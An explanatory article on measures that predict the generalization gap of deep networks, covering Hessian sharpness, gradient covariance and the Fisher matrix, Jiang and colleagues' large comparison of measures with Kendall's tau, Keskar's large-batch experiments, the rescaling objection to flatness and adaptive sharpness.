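# Generalization measures for deep networks: why curvature or gradient noise alone does not predict the generalization gap

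## The generalization gap, the Hessian and the gradient covariance

A neural network is a function with many adjustable weights. Training changes the weights step by step until the function does well on a set of examples. The goal is good performance on other examples, where the network usually does somewhat worse. This difference is the generalization gap, and a generalization measure is a number computed from the trained network to predict it. Researchers have looked mostly to two families of measures. Sharpness measures describe how the loss curves around the trained weights. Noise measures describe how much the direction in which the weights should move next varies across training examples. Each family fails in some settings when used alone, and researchers disagree about how to fix this.

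### Loss, error and the gap

A loss function scores one prediction against the correct answer, and lower is better. Classification usually uses cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. The training loss is the average over the training examples. The test loss is the average over new examples from the same source. Researchers estimate it on examples kept out of training, called a "validation set" if they also use them to make decisions along the way. A cruder score is the error, the share of wrong answers. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) uses the textbook names for its two versions, "empirical error" for the share of training examples that a classifier gets wrong and "true risk" for the probability that it gets a randomly drawn new example wrong.

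The generalization gap is a network's loss or error on test data minus its loss or error on training data. *On the interplay between noise and curvature* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2020) uses loss, while *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) uses error. The two gaps can change differently. For example, if a network assigns more and more probability to the same wrong answers on test data, its test loss rises but its test error stays the same. A network with a small gap can also perform badly. One that guesses at random among ten classes is wrong about 90% of the time on both training and test data, so its gap is close to zero.

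The generalization gap can widen when language models train repeatedly on the same text. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, trained models on the same 10 to 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text for many passes. Validation loss reached its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 passes and then rose, while training loss kept falling. Larger models reached that lowest point in fewer passes. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) describes the same pattern.

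Yang and colleagues could see the turn because they had held-out text. Jiang and colleagues require a complexity measure to work without held-out data, so it may depend on the trained model, the optimizer and the training data, but not on a validation set. One reason for this is that a held-out score shows that one network generalizes better than another but doesn't explain why. Jiang and colleagues hope that an explanation would lead to guarantees for safety-critical uses and better model designs. A good measure would also let people compare finished networks without setting aside examples they could train on, which matters when data are scarce, and it could help them choose training settings such as the learning rate. Naganuma, Suzuki and colleagues (2026), in *Takeuchi's Information Criteria as a Generalization Measure for Deep Neural Networks*, used one to decide which runs to abandon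 early in a search over settings, and found that it spared promising runs that the usual rule, based on validation loss, cut off too soon.

### Why network size and training loss are not enough

The obvious candidate measures are the number of weights and the training loss. Classical learning theory gives some support to using the number of weights. It bounds the gap using the capacity of the whole class of functions that a learning method can return. Capacity is roughly how flexibly the class can fit arbitrary data, and for neural networks it grows with the number of weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues explain that for modern networks these bounds are so loose that they rule out no possible value of the gap.

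In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. They then trained the same networks again after replacing every training label with a random one. The table gives their results for a small Inception-type convolutional network and a plain network with three hidden layers, both trained without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

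| Network | Weights | Training labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | random | 100% | 10.48% |

The Inception network has the same number of weights and a perfect training score in both of its rows, but its gap in error is about 14 percentage points with true labels and 90 with random ones. Random labels are an extreme case, but the gap also varies between the two true-label rows, where two networks of nearly equal size, both perfect on the same training images, have gaps of 14 and 48 points. On ImageNet, which has over a million images and a thousand classes, a larger Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% accuracy on the training images and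 0.11% on the test images. With true labels, the same network, again without those aids, reached 99.53% on the training images and 59.80% on the test images.

Interpolation means fitting the training data perfectly, or almost perfectly. It used to be considered a sign of overfitting. Zhang and colleagues also randomized only some of the labels, and found that test error rose steadily as they randomized more of them, while training error stayed at zero. The networks evidently learned whatever pattern remained and memorized the random labels.

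Researchers disagree about how puzzling this is. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, points out that much simpler models behave the same way. A polynomial of degree 150, with heavier penalties on its higher terms, fits a reasonable curve to structured data and can still pass through every point of pure noise. A Gaussian process, a standard statistical method much older than deep learning, reproduces the CIFAR-10 result with noisy labels. Wilson argues that older theory already covers such cases, through bounds that depend on which solutions a model is biased towards rather than on how many it could express. Sterkenburg and colleagues are less satisfied with explanations based on the simplicity of the individual trained model, such as its low norm or short description, because in their view no theorem links those properties to generalization as the classical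 theorems do for the capacity of a class. On either view, the weight count and the training loss are inadequate measures, since both can be equal for networks with very different gaps.

In *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning*, Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues (2017) used such observations to set requirements for a generalization measure. The measure should be much lower for a network trained on real labels than for one trained on random labels. It should fall when adding hidden units reduces test error, even though the network then has more weights. Among networks that reach zero training error by different training methods, it should be lower for those that generalize better.

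### Three matrices

Sharpness and noise measures are both computed from derivatives of the loss. Here w is the list of all d weights, ℓᵢ(w) is the loss on training example i, and L(w) is the average loss over all n examples. The gradient gᵢ is the list of first derivatives of ℓᵢ, one per weight. It points in the direction in which ℓᵢ rises fastest, so a small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss on that example.

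The Hessian H is the d × d matrix of second derivatives of the average loss:

H = (1/n) Σᵢ ∇²ℓᵢ(w)

The Hessian H measures the curvature of the training loss. At a minimum, where the slope is zero, a small change δ in the weights raises the loss by about ½ δᵀHδ. Sharpness is the general name for how much such changes raise the loss, and H determines it when the changes are very small.

The gradient covariance C uses first derivatives only. It averages the outer product of each example's gradient with itself, meaning the matrix that holds every product of two of the gradient's entries:

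C = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢgᵢᵀ

If every example has a zero gradient, C is zero. If examples have large gradients in opposite directions, the gradients cancel in the average but not in C, because squaring removes the signs. C is the uncentred covariance, which equals the ordinary (centred) covariance plus the outer product of the average gradient with itself, so the two are equal wherever the average gradient is zero.

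The Fisher matrix F has the same form as C, with one change. For each input, one draws the label from the network's own predicted distribution instead of taking it from the data:

F = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ĝᵢĝᵢᵀ]

Here ĝᵢ is the gradient for input i with a label drawn this way, and E is the average over draws. Thomas and colleagues class F with H as a curvature matrix, even though it looks like a noise matrix, and class C as the noise matrix. All three are equal if the model's predicted distribution is exactly that of the data. Confusingly, many papers call C the "empirical Fisher". Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, object that C is not an estimate of F, since its labels come from the data and not from the model, and suggest that the name may be a historical misnomer.

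The averages can be over the training set, as above, or over the whole data distribution. The formulas are the same, but only the training-set averages can be computed without new data.

### H and C by hand

Take a model with two weights that predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ from an input (x₁, x₂), and let the loss on an example with label y be half the squared residual, ½r², where r is the prediction minus y. There are three training examples. The first two have the same input and different labels, so no choice of weights can satisfy both. The training loss is lowest at w₁ = 2, w₂ = 1, which gives these values:

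| Example | Input | Label | Prediction | Residual r | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | 3 | 2 | −1 | (−1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 2) | 2 | 2 | 0 | (0, 0) |

By the chain rule, each gradient is the residual times the input. The three gradients add up to zero, as they must at a minimum of the loss.

For H, differentiate once more. The residual changes with w₁ at the rate x₁ and with w₂ at the rate x₂, so the second derivatives for one example are x₁², x₁x₂ and x₂². The label has dropped out. Examples 1 and 2 each contribute a 1 in the top left corner, and example 3 contributes a 4 in the bottom right. Dividing by three gives, with a semicolon between the rows:

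H = [2/3, 0 ; 0, 4/3]

A change of 0.1 in the first weight therefore raises the training loss by about 0.003, and the same change in the second weight raises it by about 0.007.

For C, square the gradients instead. Examples 1 and 2 each contribute a 1 in the top left corner, since (−1)² = 1, and example 3 contributes nothing:

C = [2/3, 0 ; 0, 0]

The loss curves most steeply along the second weight, but the examples' gradients differ only along the first. F equals H here because a loss of half the squared residual corresponds to a model whose labels have variance one around its prediction. When labels are drawn from that model, the squared residual averages one, whatever the real labels are.

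If the first two labels change to −1 and 5, the best weights and H stay the same, but the residuals become 3 and −3, and the top left entry of C rises from 2/3 to 6. If both labels are 2 instead, the model fits perfectly and C becomes zero, but H is still unchanged. Kunstner and colleagues show that, for squared loss in general, C weights each example's contribution by its squared residual, while F does not. An interpolating network's residuals are all close to zero, so its C is close to zero on the training data even where the loss around it is sharply curved.

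Zhang and colleagues consider a linear model with more weights than examples, which can fit its training data in infinitely many ways, some of which generalize well and some badly. The Hessian H is the same at all of these solutions, so curvature cannot be used to distinguish them. In a deep network, H does depend on the weights, so sharpness measures may be able to distinguish solutions that generalize well from those that don't.

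### From a matrix to a number

A measure has to be a single number, and for a real network the matrix is too large to write down. The small Inception network in the table above has about 1.65 million weights, so its Hessian has about 2.7 trillion entries, which take up about 11 terabytes at four bytes each. Papers such as *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) therefore use a few summary numbers. The two most common are the trace and the top eigenvalue.

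The trace is the sum of the entries on the diagonal. For H it adds up the curvature along every weight, and dividing by d gives the average. For C it is the average squared length of the examples' gradients. The top eigenvalue of H is the curvature in the most curved direction, which may combine many weights. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) describes the trace of H as average curvature and the top eigenvalue as worst-case curvature. In the worked example H has trace 2 and top eigenvalue 4/3, while for C both numbers are 2/3. Reducing the matrices to these numbers loses the fact that the examples disagree along the less curved of the two directions.

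The choice of Hessian summary, such as the trace or the top eigenvalue, can matter a good deal. In the networks studied in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal* (2026), the top eigenvalue was typically only 12 to 14% of the trace, so most of the curvature lay outside the sharpest direction.

Neither the top eigenvalue nor the trace requires storing the full matrix H, because a computer can multiply H by any chosen vector without it. Repeating that multiplication, and rescaling the result each time, turns almost any starting vector towards the direction of the eigenvalue with the largest absolute value, which near a minimum is normally the top one. For the trace, the software package *PyHessian* (2019) uses Hutchinson's method, which fills a vector v with random signs (+1 or −1), computes vᵀHv, and averages the result over many draws. In the worked example every draw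 gives exactly 2, because H has no off-diagonal entries. Granziol and Juarev (2026) used related techniques in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale* to estimate how the Hessian's eigenvalues are distributed in open language models of up to 100 billion parameters, so computing power is no longer the main obstacle to testing curvature on large models.

### Four views of the cure

Some researchers still use curvature alone but look for a better way to define or summarize it, as in *Flatness After All?* (2025). Thomas and colleagues, and later Naganuma and colleagues, combine H and C in the Takeuchi information criterion. Neyshabur and colleagues combine sharpness with the norm of the weights, a measure of the network's complexity. In *Position*, Zhang and Louis (2025) consider many of the measures computed from trained weights too fragile to trust, and turn instead to the functions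 a network tends to produce before training.

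## The first large comparison of single measures

Until 2019, most papers that proposed a generalization measure tested it on only a few networks, which can easily mislead. Suppose three networks differ only in batch size (the number of examples used for each weight update), and both the measure and the generalization gap rise with batch size. The measure ranks the three networks' gaps perfectly, but batch size may have caused both changes, and the measure may not predict the gap when other training choices vary. Jiang and colleagues therefore trained thousands of networks, varied seven training choices together, and computed more than 40 measures. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the results.

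Jiang and colleagues chose to judge measures by their correlation with the generalization gap, and tried to control that correlation carefully, because the alternatives had drawbacks. One alternative is to judge a measure by the bound it gives on the gap, but almost all such bounds are too loose to be informative. Another is to penalize the measure during training and check whether the network generalizes better. However, a penalty can make training harder, and it changes nothing if the optimizer already keeps the measure low.

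### The networks and the stopping rule

The networks were small convolutional ones, built by stacking identical blocks of three layers. Each training choice took three values:

| Training choice | Values |
|---|---|
| Batch size | 32, 64, 128 |
| Dropout (share of units switched off at random during training) | 0, 0.25, 0.5 |
| Learning rate | three starting values per optimizer |
| Depth | 2, 4 or 8 blocks |
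| Optimizer | SGD with momentum, Adam, RMSProp |
| Weight decay | none and two positive values per optimizer |
| Width | 192, 384 or 768 channels |

Jiang and colleagues trained one network on CIFAR-10 for each combination of these values, which gives 3⁷ = 2,187 networks. They repeated the experiment five times and ran it once on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, bringing the total above 10,000 networks.

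Jiang and colleagues stopped training each network when its cross-entropy on the training data fell to 0.01. They discarded the networks that never reached this value, which were fewer than 5% of the total. If they had instead trained every network for the same number of epochs, or passes through the data, the networks would have finished with different training losses because some learn faster than others. The training loss could then predict the gap quite well, and a measure could get a good score just by tracking how far training had progressed. Training error would be a less useful stopping criterion than loss because it fluctuates more and no longer distinguishes between networks once it reaches zero.

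The rule worked only approximately. The researchers estimated the loss from 100 random batches because computing it repeatedly on all 50,000 images would have taken too much computation, and the final losses are scattered around 0.01. Ranking the networks by these small differences was still somewhat better than chance, and better than ranking them by the norm of the weights.

For a similar reason, the study left out data augmentation, which is training on altered copies of the images. Augmented networks tend to generalize better and often cannot reach a loss of 0.01, so any measure that reflects training loss could distinguish them from the others. The networks used batch normalization, which standardizes the signals between layers during training. Jiang and colleagues merged it into the preceding layer's weights before computing the measures, because changing a network's weights can change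 its sharpness even when the network still computes the same function.

Most of the networks classified more than 99% of their training images correctly, so ranking them by generalization gap is nearly the same as ranking them by test error.

### Kendall's τ and the granulated score

A good measure should put networks in the same order as their gaps do. Kendall's τ, a rank correlation from 1938, scores this by looking at every pair of networks:

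τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Suppose networks A, B and C have gaps of 10, 14 and 20 percentage points, and a measure gives them the values 3, 7 and 5. It orders the pairs A, B and A, C correctly, but it puts B above C although C has the larger gap. So τ = (2 − 1)/3 = 1/3. A perfect ranking gives 1, a reversed one gives −1, and an unrelated measure gives about 0. A pair with tied values adds nothing to the numerator.

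A single τ over all 2,187 networks can mislead. Jiang and colleagues imagine a measure that ranks networks only by depth and orders those of equal depth at random. This measure could not help anyone choose a learning rate, but it would get a τ of 0.362 in their experiment, because two thirds of all pairs differ in depth and the deeper network had the smaller gap in about 77% of those pairs.

Their remedy is the granulated score Ψ. To compute it, fix six of the seven training choices and let the seventh take its three values. This gives a group of three networks, like A, B and C above, with its own τ. Each training choice has 3⁶ = 729 such groups, and the average of their τ values is the measure's score for that choice, written ψ. The average of the seven ψ values is Ψ:

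Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇) / 7

The imaginary depth measure scores well for depth and around zero for the other six choices, so its Ψ cannot be much above one seventh. Jiang and colleagues put it at 0.11. *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* still uses the granulated score in 2026, for the same reason: large changes in architecture or training settings can dominate a global correlation.

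Ψ is easier to interpret as an error rate. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, convert it with (1 − Ψ)/2, which is the average share of pairs that a measure puts in the wrong order. A Ψ of 0.4 means that the measure gets 30% of comparisons wrong on average, compared with 50% for guessing. They also object to the averaging, because it can hide settings where a measure always fails, and prefer to score each measure by its worst case. Ψ also uses only pairs of networks that differ in exactly one training choice, which are about 15,000 of the roughly 2.4 million pairs that the 2,187 networks form.

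### A test for common causes

Even within these groups, a training choice might affect both the measure and the gap without the two being otherwise related. Jiang and colleagues added a second test for this, based on conditional mutual information. For each pair of networks, they recorded which had the higher value of the measure and which had the larger gap. Mutual information is the amount by which knowing the first reduces uncertainty about the second, here on a scale from 0 to 1. They computed it with up to two of the training choices known and kept the lowest result. If a measure is related to the gap only through depth, for example, the result should drop to about zero once depth is known. Fixing all seven choices would be the strictest test, but it would leave nothing to vary.

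The test does not account for direction, so a measure that ranks networks backwards can score well. Magnitude-aware sharpness, which had the best Ψ, scored 0.054. A spectral bound with a Ψ of −0.508 scored 0.056. Gradient variance at the end of training scored 0.033, and a random measure scored nearly zero.

### What the measures compute

Jiang and colleagues define a network's sharpness by how much its weights can change without raising the training error too far. For worst-case sharpness, they look for the largest α such that no change of at most α in each weight pushes the training error above 10%. The measure is 1/α², so a smaller α means a sharper network. To find α, they try different values and, for each one, use gradient ascent on the loss to search for the most damaging change.

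The version "with weight norm" multiplies this by the squared norm of the weights ‖w‖², giving, up to terms that are the same for every network,

‖w‖² · log(2d) / (4α²)

where d is the number of weights. The PAC-Bayes form is ‖w‖²/(4σ²). It takes its name from a family of bounds on the error of randomly perturbed networks, and σ is the largest amount of random noise in the weights that keeps the *average* training error at or below 10%.

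Magnitude-aware sharpness, a form of adaptive sharpness, scales the change in each weight to the size of that weight plus a tiny constant. A change of fixed size flips the sign of many small weights, which does great damage. Scaling is meant to avoid this, because a change smaller than the weight cannot flip its sign. Jiang and colleagues note that this measure is close to the one Keskar and colleagues proposed in 2016.

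None of these measures uses the Hessian H, so the study has no score for its trace or top eigenvalue. Raising the training error from almost zero to 10% takes a sizeable change in the weights, and H describes how the loss behaves only under very small changes.

Gradient variance is the variance of the loss gradient across training examples. Expressed as a single number, it is the trace of the centred gradient covariance. Jiang and colleagues computed it after the first epoch and at the end of training.

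The remaining measures describe complexity. The weight norm is the sum of all squared weights. The path norm is the product of the squared weights along each path from an input to an output, summed over all paths. The spectral bound is the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch its input, with some corrections.

### The scores

The table gives the CIFAR-10 scores, with the three single columns that best show how the measures differ. The "noisy oracle" is a benchmark that uses the true gap itself, plus random noise with a standard deviation of two percentage points.

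| Measure | Ψ | Overall τ | Dropout | Depth | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude-aware sharpness | 0.516 | 0.484 | 0.148 | 0.824 | 0.269 |
| Noisy oracle | 0.487 | 0.714 | 0.657 | 0.717 | 0.360 |
| Worst-case sharpness, no norm | 0.406 | 0.399 | −0.326 | 0.776 | 0.263 |
| Worst-case sharpness with weight norm | 0.398 | 0.400 | −0.359 | 0.816 | 0.185 |
| PAC-Bayes form | 0.360 | 0.293 | −0.076 | 0.546 | −0.086 |
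| PAC-Bayes form, no norm | 0.346 | 0.303 | −0.033 | 0.200 | 0.056 |
| Path norm | 0.311 | 0.373 | 0.270 | 0.934 | 0.178 |
| Gradient variance, end of training | 0.292 | 0.311 | 0.119 | 0.141 | 0.230 |
| Gradient variance, after one epoch | 0.098 | 0.070 | 0.378 | −0.517 | 0.037 |
| Weight norm | 0.052 | 0.073 | −0.516 | 0.330 | −0.170 |
| Number of weights | −0.154 | −0.175 | 0.000 | −0.909 | −0.171 |
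| Spectral bound | −0.434 | −0.537 | −0.762 | −0.908 | −0.240 |

Scores in the width column are low for every measure and even for the oracle, which suggests that width changed the gap too little to rank the networks reliably. Dziugaite and colleagues had the same problem in their own experiments, where only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons remained after they discarded those in which the difference in gap was within the noise.

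Most of the sharpness measures fail on dropout. More dropout usually reduces the gap but increases worst-case sharpness, so these measures rank the networks in the wrong order. Dropout also increases the weight norm, but the norm accounts for little of the combined formula's failure, since removing it only moves the dropout score from −0.359 to −0.326. Scaling the perturbation to the size of each weight helps far more and makes the score positive.

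The depth column mostly reflects how a formula depends on network size. When two networks differed only in depth, the deeper one had the smaller gap in about 95% of comparisons, so any quantity that grows with depth scores near −0.9. This explains much of the spectral bound's poor result, though its score is also negative for the other six choices. Path norm benefits because it tends to fall with depth, and depth alone supplies over 40% of its Ψ.

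### What each view takes from the scores

The top row, magnitude-aware sharpness, gives some support to using sharpness alone. It is positive in every column, beats the noisy oracle on Ψ, and orders about 76% of pairs correctly. Its Ψ was also stable, averaging 0.512 over the five repeats and reaching 0.517 on SVHN. The comparison with the oracle on Ψ somewhat overstates its strength, since the oracle does much better on overall τ, where pairs may differ in several choices at once.

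Gradient variance at the end of training is the measure in the table most relevant to combining curvature with noise. Jiang and colleagues stress that it correlates positively with the generalization gap for every training choice, which they believe they were the first to observe, and they think it also captures a kind of flatness. But the correlation is weak and less consistent than the table suggests. Over the five repeats, the average Ψ was only 0.221, with 0.004 for dropout, and on SVHN it was 0.131, with −0.186 for dropout. Gradient variance after one epoch had little predictive value and ranked networks of different depths mostly in the wrong order.

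The results look worst for combining sharpness with complexity, which Neyshabur, a co-author of this study, had argued for two years earlier. Both formulas that multiply sharpness by the weight norm did worse than magnitude-aware sharpness, which has no norm term, and removing the norm from them made almost no difference. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) accept that these scores cast doubt on complexity as a second factor, but suggest that the information may get lost when a fixed formula reduces sharpness and complexity to one number.

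Several of the study's less prominent scores support them. In the PAC-Bayes form, the norm raises the depth score from 0.200 to 0.546 and lowers the width score from 0.056 to −0.086, but the average largely hides these effects. The choice of norm also matters, since measuring the weights' distance from their starting values instead of from zero cuts the Ψ of the PAC-Bayes form from 0.360 to 0.066. When Jiang and colleagues put magnitude-aware sharpness into a full bound, its Ψ fell from 0.516 to −0.059. That bound adds up a term for every weight, and its depth and width scores are identical to those for counting weights.

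A complexity measure can do well without using sharpness. Multiplying the squared norms of all the layers gives a Ψ of 0.117. Taking the geometric mean of the same numbers and multiplying it by the number of layers gives 0.378, about as good as worst-case sharpness with the weight norm. The two versions agree on six of the training choices and differ only on depth, where the product scores −0.909 and the version with the geometric mean scores 0.913. So a low score for one formula is weak evidence against the quantities it uses.

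Sceptics of all measures computed from trained weights can also cite that last example, since a measure is hard to trust when its score depends so heavily on an arbitrary detail. They can add that even the best measure gets about a quarter of the comparisons wrong, in an experiment designed to make those comparisons clean. The ranking also depends on when training stops. When Jiang and colleagues stopped at a loss of 0.1 instead of 0.01, the score for magnitude-aware sharpness fell to 0.256 and path norm had the best score, 0.345. The results reported for path norm are also inconsistent. The paper's appendix gives it a Ψ of 0.280 and a negative dropout score for the main CIFAR-10 networks, although the average over five repeats, 0.298, is close to the figure in the table above.

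Dziugaite and colleagues trained different networks, without dropout, and found some of the same broad pattern. Path norm and PAC-Bayes measures of flatness again did well on average, while spectral measures did poorly.

### Limits of the study

Jiang and colleagues call Ψ a "small step" towards finding causes, and expect varying more training choices to bring them closer. They varied seven choices and studied only image classification, using two datasets and convolutional networks much smaller than those used in practice. They also kept the training set size fixed within each dataset, so the scores cannot show whether a measure falls as it should when a network gets more data.

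The study did not include the Takeuchi information criterion or any other formula that combines H with the gradient covariance C. It scored gradient variance and large-perturbation sharpness separately, and two weak or moderate scores don't show how well a combination would do.

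## The case for sharpness alone

Some researchers think sharpness alone is enough for a generalization measure if it is defined properly. The idea goes back to the 1990s, and the success of magnitude-aware sharpness in Jiang and colleagues' comparison supports it.

### Why a flat minimum should generalize better

The training loss and the test loss are averages over different examples, so they reach their lowest points at slightly different weights. Suppose the test loss is the training loss shifted by a small distance s. Training ends at the minimum of the training loss, a distance s from the minimum of the test loss. If the curvature at the minimum is h, the test loss exceeds the training loss by about ½hs². With a shift of 0.1, this gap is 0.005 where the curvature is 1, and 0.5 where it is 100. With many weights, the shift is a vector and the curvature is a matrix H, so the gap is about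 ½sᵀHs. *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning* (Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the idea with a sketch of one flat and one sharp minimum.

This argument ranks networks correctly only if the shift is about the same size for all of them. Researchers who combine curvature with gradient noise dispute that it is.

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave a different argument in 1997. They called a minimum flat if it belongs to a wide, connected region of weights across which the error hardly changes. The weights at such a minimum can be rounded coarsely without raising the error much. If a weight can be off by 0.1 instead of 0.001, it needs two fewer decimal digits. A flat minimum therefore has a shorter description, and by the principle of minimum description length, models with shorter descriptions should generalize better.

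### The large-batch experiment

Keskar and colleagues brought the idea into deep learning while studying why networks trained with large batches often did worse on test data. Large batches make it easier to spread training over many processors. The team trained six networks, five times each, with batches of 256 examples and again with batches of 10% of the training set, which is 5,000 images for CIFAR. Each run continued until the loss stopped improving.

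To measure sharpness, they searched a small box around the trained weights for the highest training loss. The box lets each weight wᵢ change by up to ε(|wᵢ| + 1), and the measure is

100 × (highest loss in the box − L) / (1 + L)

where L is the training loss at the centre. The table uses ε = 0.001. MNIST contains handwritten digits, TIMIT recorded speech, and CIFAR-100 photographs in 100 classes.

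| Network and data | Test accuracy, small batch | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, small batch | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.23 | 205.14 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.39 | 310.64 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.58 | 707.23 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.68 | 925.32 |
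| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.85 | 258.75 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.83 | 421.84 |

Since L is close to zero, a sharpness of 925 means the loss reaches about 9 somewhere in the box, and 8.68 means it reaches about 0.09. Average training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so lower test accuracy means a larger gap between training and test error. In all six comparisons, the large-batch network was sharper and had lower test accuracy than the small-batch one. But a larger difference in sharpness didn't always come with a larger difference in accuracy. On MNIST the large-batch network was 167 times as sharp and its accuracy was 0.2 points lower, while the shallow CIFAR-100 network was only 9 times as sharp and its accuracy was 3.1 points lower.

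Keskar and colleagues suggest that gradient noise causes the difference. The noise in small-batch gradients pushes the weights out of sharp minima but not out of flat ones. To test this, they saved a small-batch network after each of 100 epochs and continued training from each copy with large batches. Copies from the first few epochs ended up in sharp minima and generalized badly. Later copies ended up in flat minima and generalized well, apparently because the small-batch training had already found one.

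Another of their results weakens the link between sharpness and generalization. When they trained the four image networks on rotated, shifted and mirrored copies of the images, large batches did about as well as small ones. The deep CIFAR-10 network reached a test accuracy of 90.26% with large batches and 89.82% with small ones. The small-batch networks stayed about as flat as before, but the large-batch CIFAR-10 network still had a sharpness of 469, around 50 times that of its small-batch counterpart.

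Later work also showed that large batches need not generalize worse. *Train longer, generalize better* (2017) traced the generalization gap to the smaller number of weight updates and removed it by adjusting that number. The survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021) describes how Goyal and colleagues trained on ImageNet with batches of 8,192 images without losing accuracy. They raised the learning rate in proportion to the batch size after a gradual warm-up.

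Work on learning rates separately supports the flatness view. In theory, gradient descent with learning rate η is stable only while the top eigenvalue of H is below 2/η, which is 200 for a rate of 0.01. Wang and Roberts (2024), in *Can Stability Be Detrimental?*, found that large learning rates improved generalization only when they were large enough to violate this condition, and that the resulting instabilities moved the weights to flatter regions. They also found that, in some cases, how far the Hessian's eigenvectors had rotated during training predicted generalization better than sharpness did.

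### The rescaling objection

In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed how to make a network arbitrarily sharp without changing what it computes. Their argument uses the ReLU, a common unit that outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so one can multiply all the weights of one layer by α and divide those of the next layer by α without changing the network's output for any input.

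Take the smallest two-layer network, with one weight in each layer. It computes w₂ · max(0, w₁x). Suppose the only training example has input 1 and label 1, and the loss is half the squared residual. For positive weights the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)², which is zero at w₁ = w₂ = 1. At that point

H = [1, 1 ; 1, 1]

with trace 2 and top eigenvalue 2. Now let α = 10, so that w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. The product w₁w₂ is still 1 and the network's function is unchanged, but the Hessian becomes

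H = [0.01, 1 ; 1, 100]

and both its trace and its top eigenvalue are 100.01. The same happens in a two-layer network of any size. With α = 10, second derivatives that involve only first-layer weights fall by a factor of 100, those that involve only second-layer weights rise by a factor of 100, and mixed ones stay the same.

Any network of this kind that generalizes well therefore has an equally good counterpart with an enormous trace and top eigenvalue. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber define flatness as the volume of the connected region where the loss stays nearly constant. Dinh and colleagues show that this volume is infinite at every minimum of such a network, so it can't distinguish any two of them. Keskar's measure fails because the 1 in the formula for its box lets even a tiny weight change by about ε. One can therefore shrink a layer's weights until the permitted change is enough to set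 them all to zero. The network then gives the same output for every input, and its loss is high.

Dinh and colleagues also argue, more generally, that the choice of weights as coordinates is arbitrary. If we write a weight as w = 10u and treat u as the weight, the curvature increases by a factor of 100. A nonlinear change of coordinates can raise the curvature at one minimum and lower it at another, and so reverse which one is sharper.

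None of this shows that ordinary training produces networks like the one with weights 10 and 0.1. Dinh and colleagues accept that, among the minima standard training finds, those that generalize well have tended to be flatter. They conclude that flatness needs a more careful definition, and several groups have since tried to provide one.

### Adaptive sharpness

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, limit the size of each weight's change relative to the weight itself. Their adaptive sharpness is

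max L(w + ε) − L(w), over all changes ε with ‖T⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ

where T = diag(|w|) is the matrix with the absolute values of the weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying by T⁻¹ divides each change by the size of its weight, and ρ sets the limit.

If each weight in the small network above can change by up to 10%, the worst change turns weights of 1 and 1 into 1.1 and 1.1, whose product is 1.21. It turns weights of 10 and 0.1 into 11 and 0.11, whose product is also 1.21. The loss rises by 0.022 in both cases. If each weight could instead change by a fixed 0.1, the loss would rise by 0.022 in the first case and by 0.52 in the second.

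Kwon and colleagues prove that adaptive sharpness stays the same under every rescaling of layers or single units that leaves the loss unchanged. The proof does not cover nonlinear changes of coordinates. They used Jiang and colleagues' scores to compare adaptive with ordinary sharpness on networks that differed in batch size, learning rate, weight decay and dropout. In the table, the "total" limit applies to the length of the whole vector of weight changes, and the "largest" limit applies to the biggest single change.

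| Limit on | Measure | Overall τ | Ψ | Weight decay only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Ordinary | 0.174 | 0.259 | −0.297 |
| Total | Adaptive | 0.636 | 0.429 | 0.534 |
| Largest | Ordinary | 0.257 | 0.316 | −0.469 |
| Largest | Adaptive | 0.616 | 0.626 | 0.656 |

Nearly all of the improvement in Ψ comes from weight decay. That fits the theory, since weight decay directly shrinks the weights, and a change of fixed size matters more to a small weight than to a large one. Ordinary sharpness already did almost as well for batch size and learning rate.

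For very small changes, adaptive sharpness depends on the adaptive Hessian, which Cheng and colleagues use:

diag(|w|) H diag(|w|)

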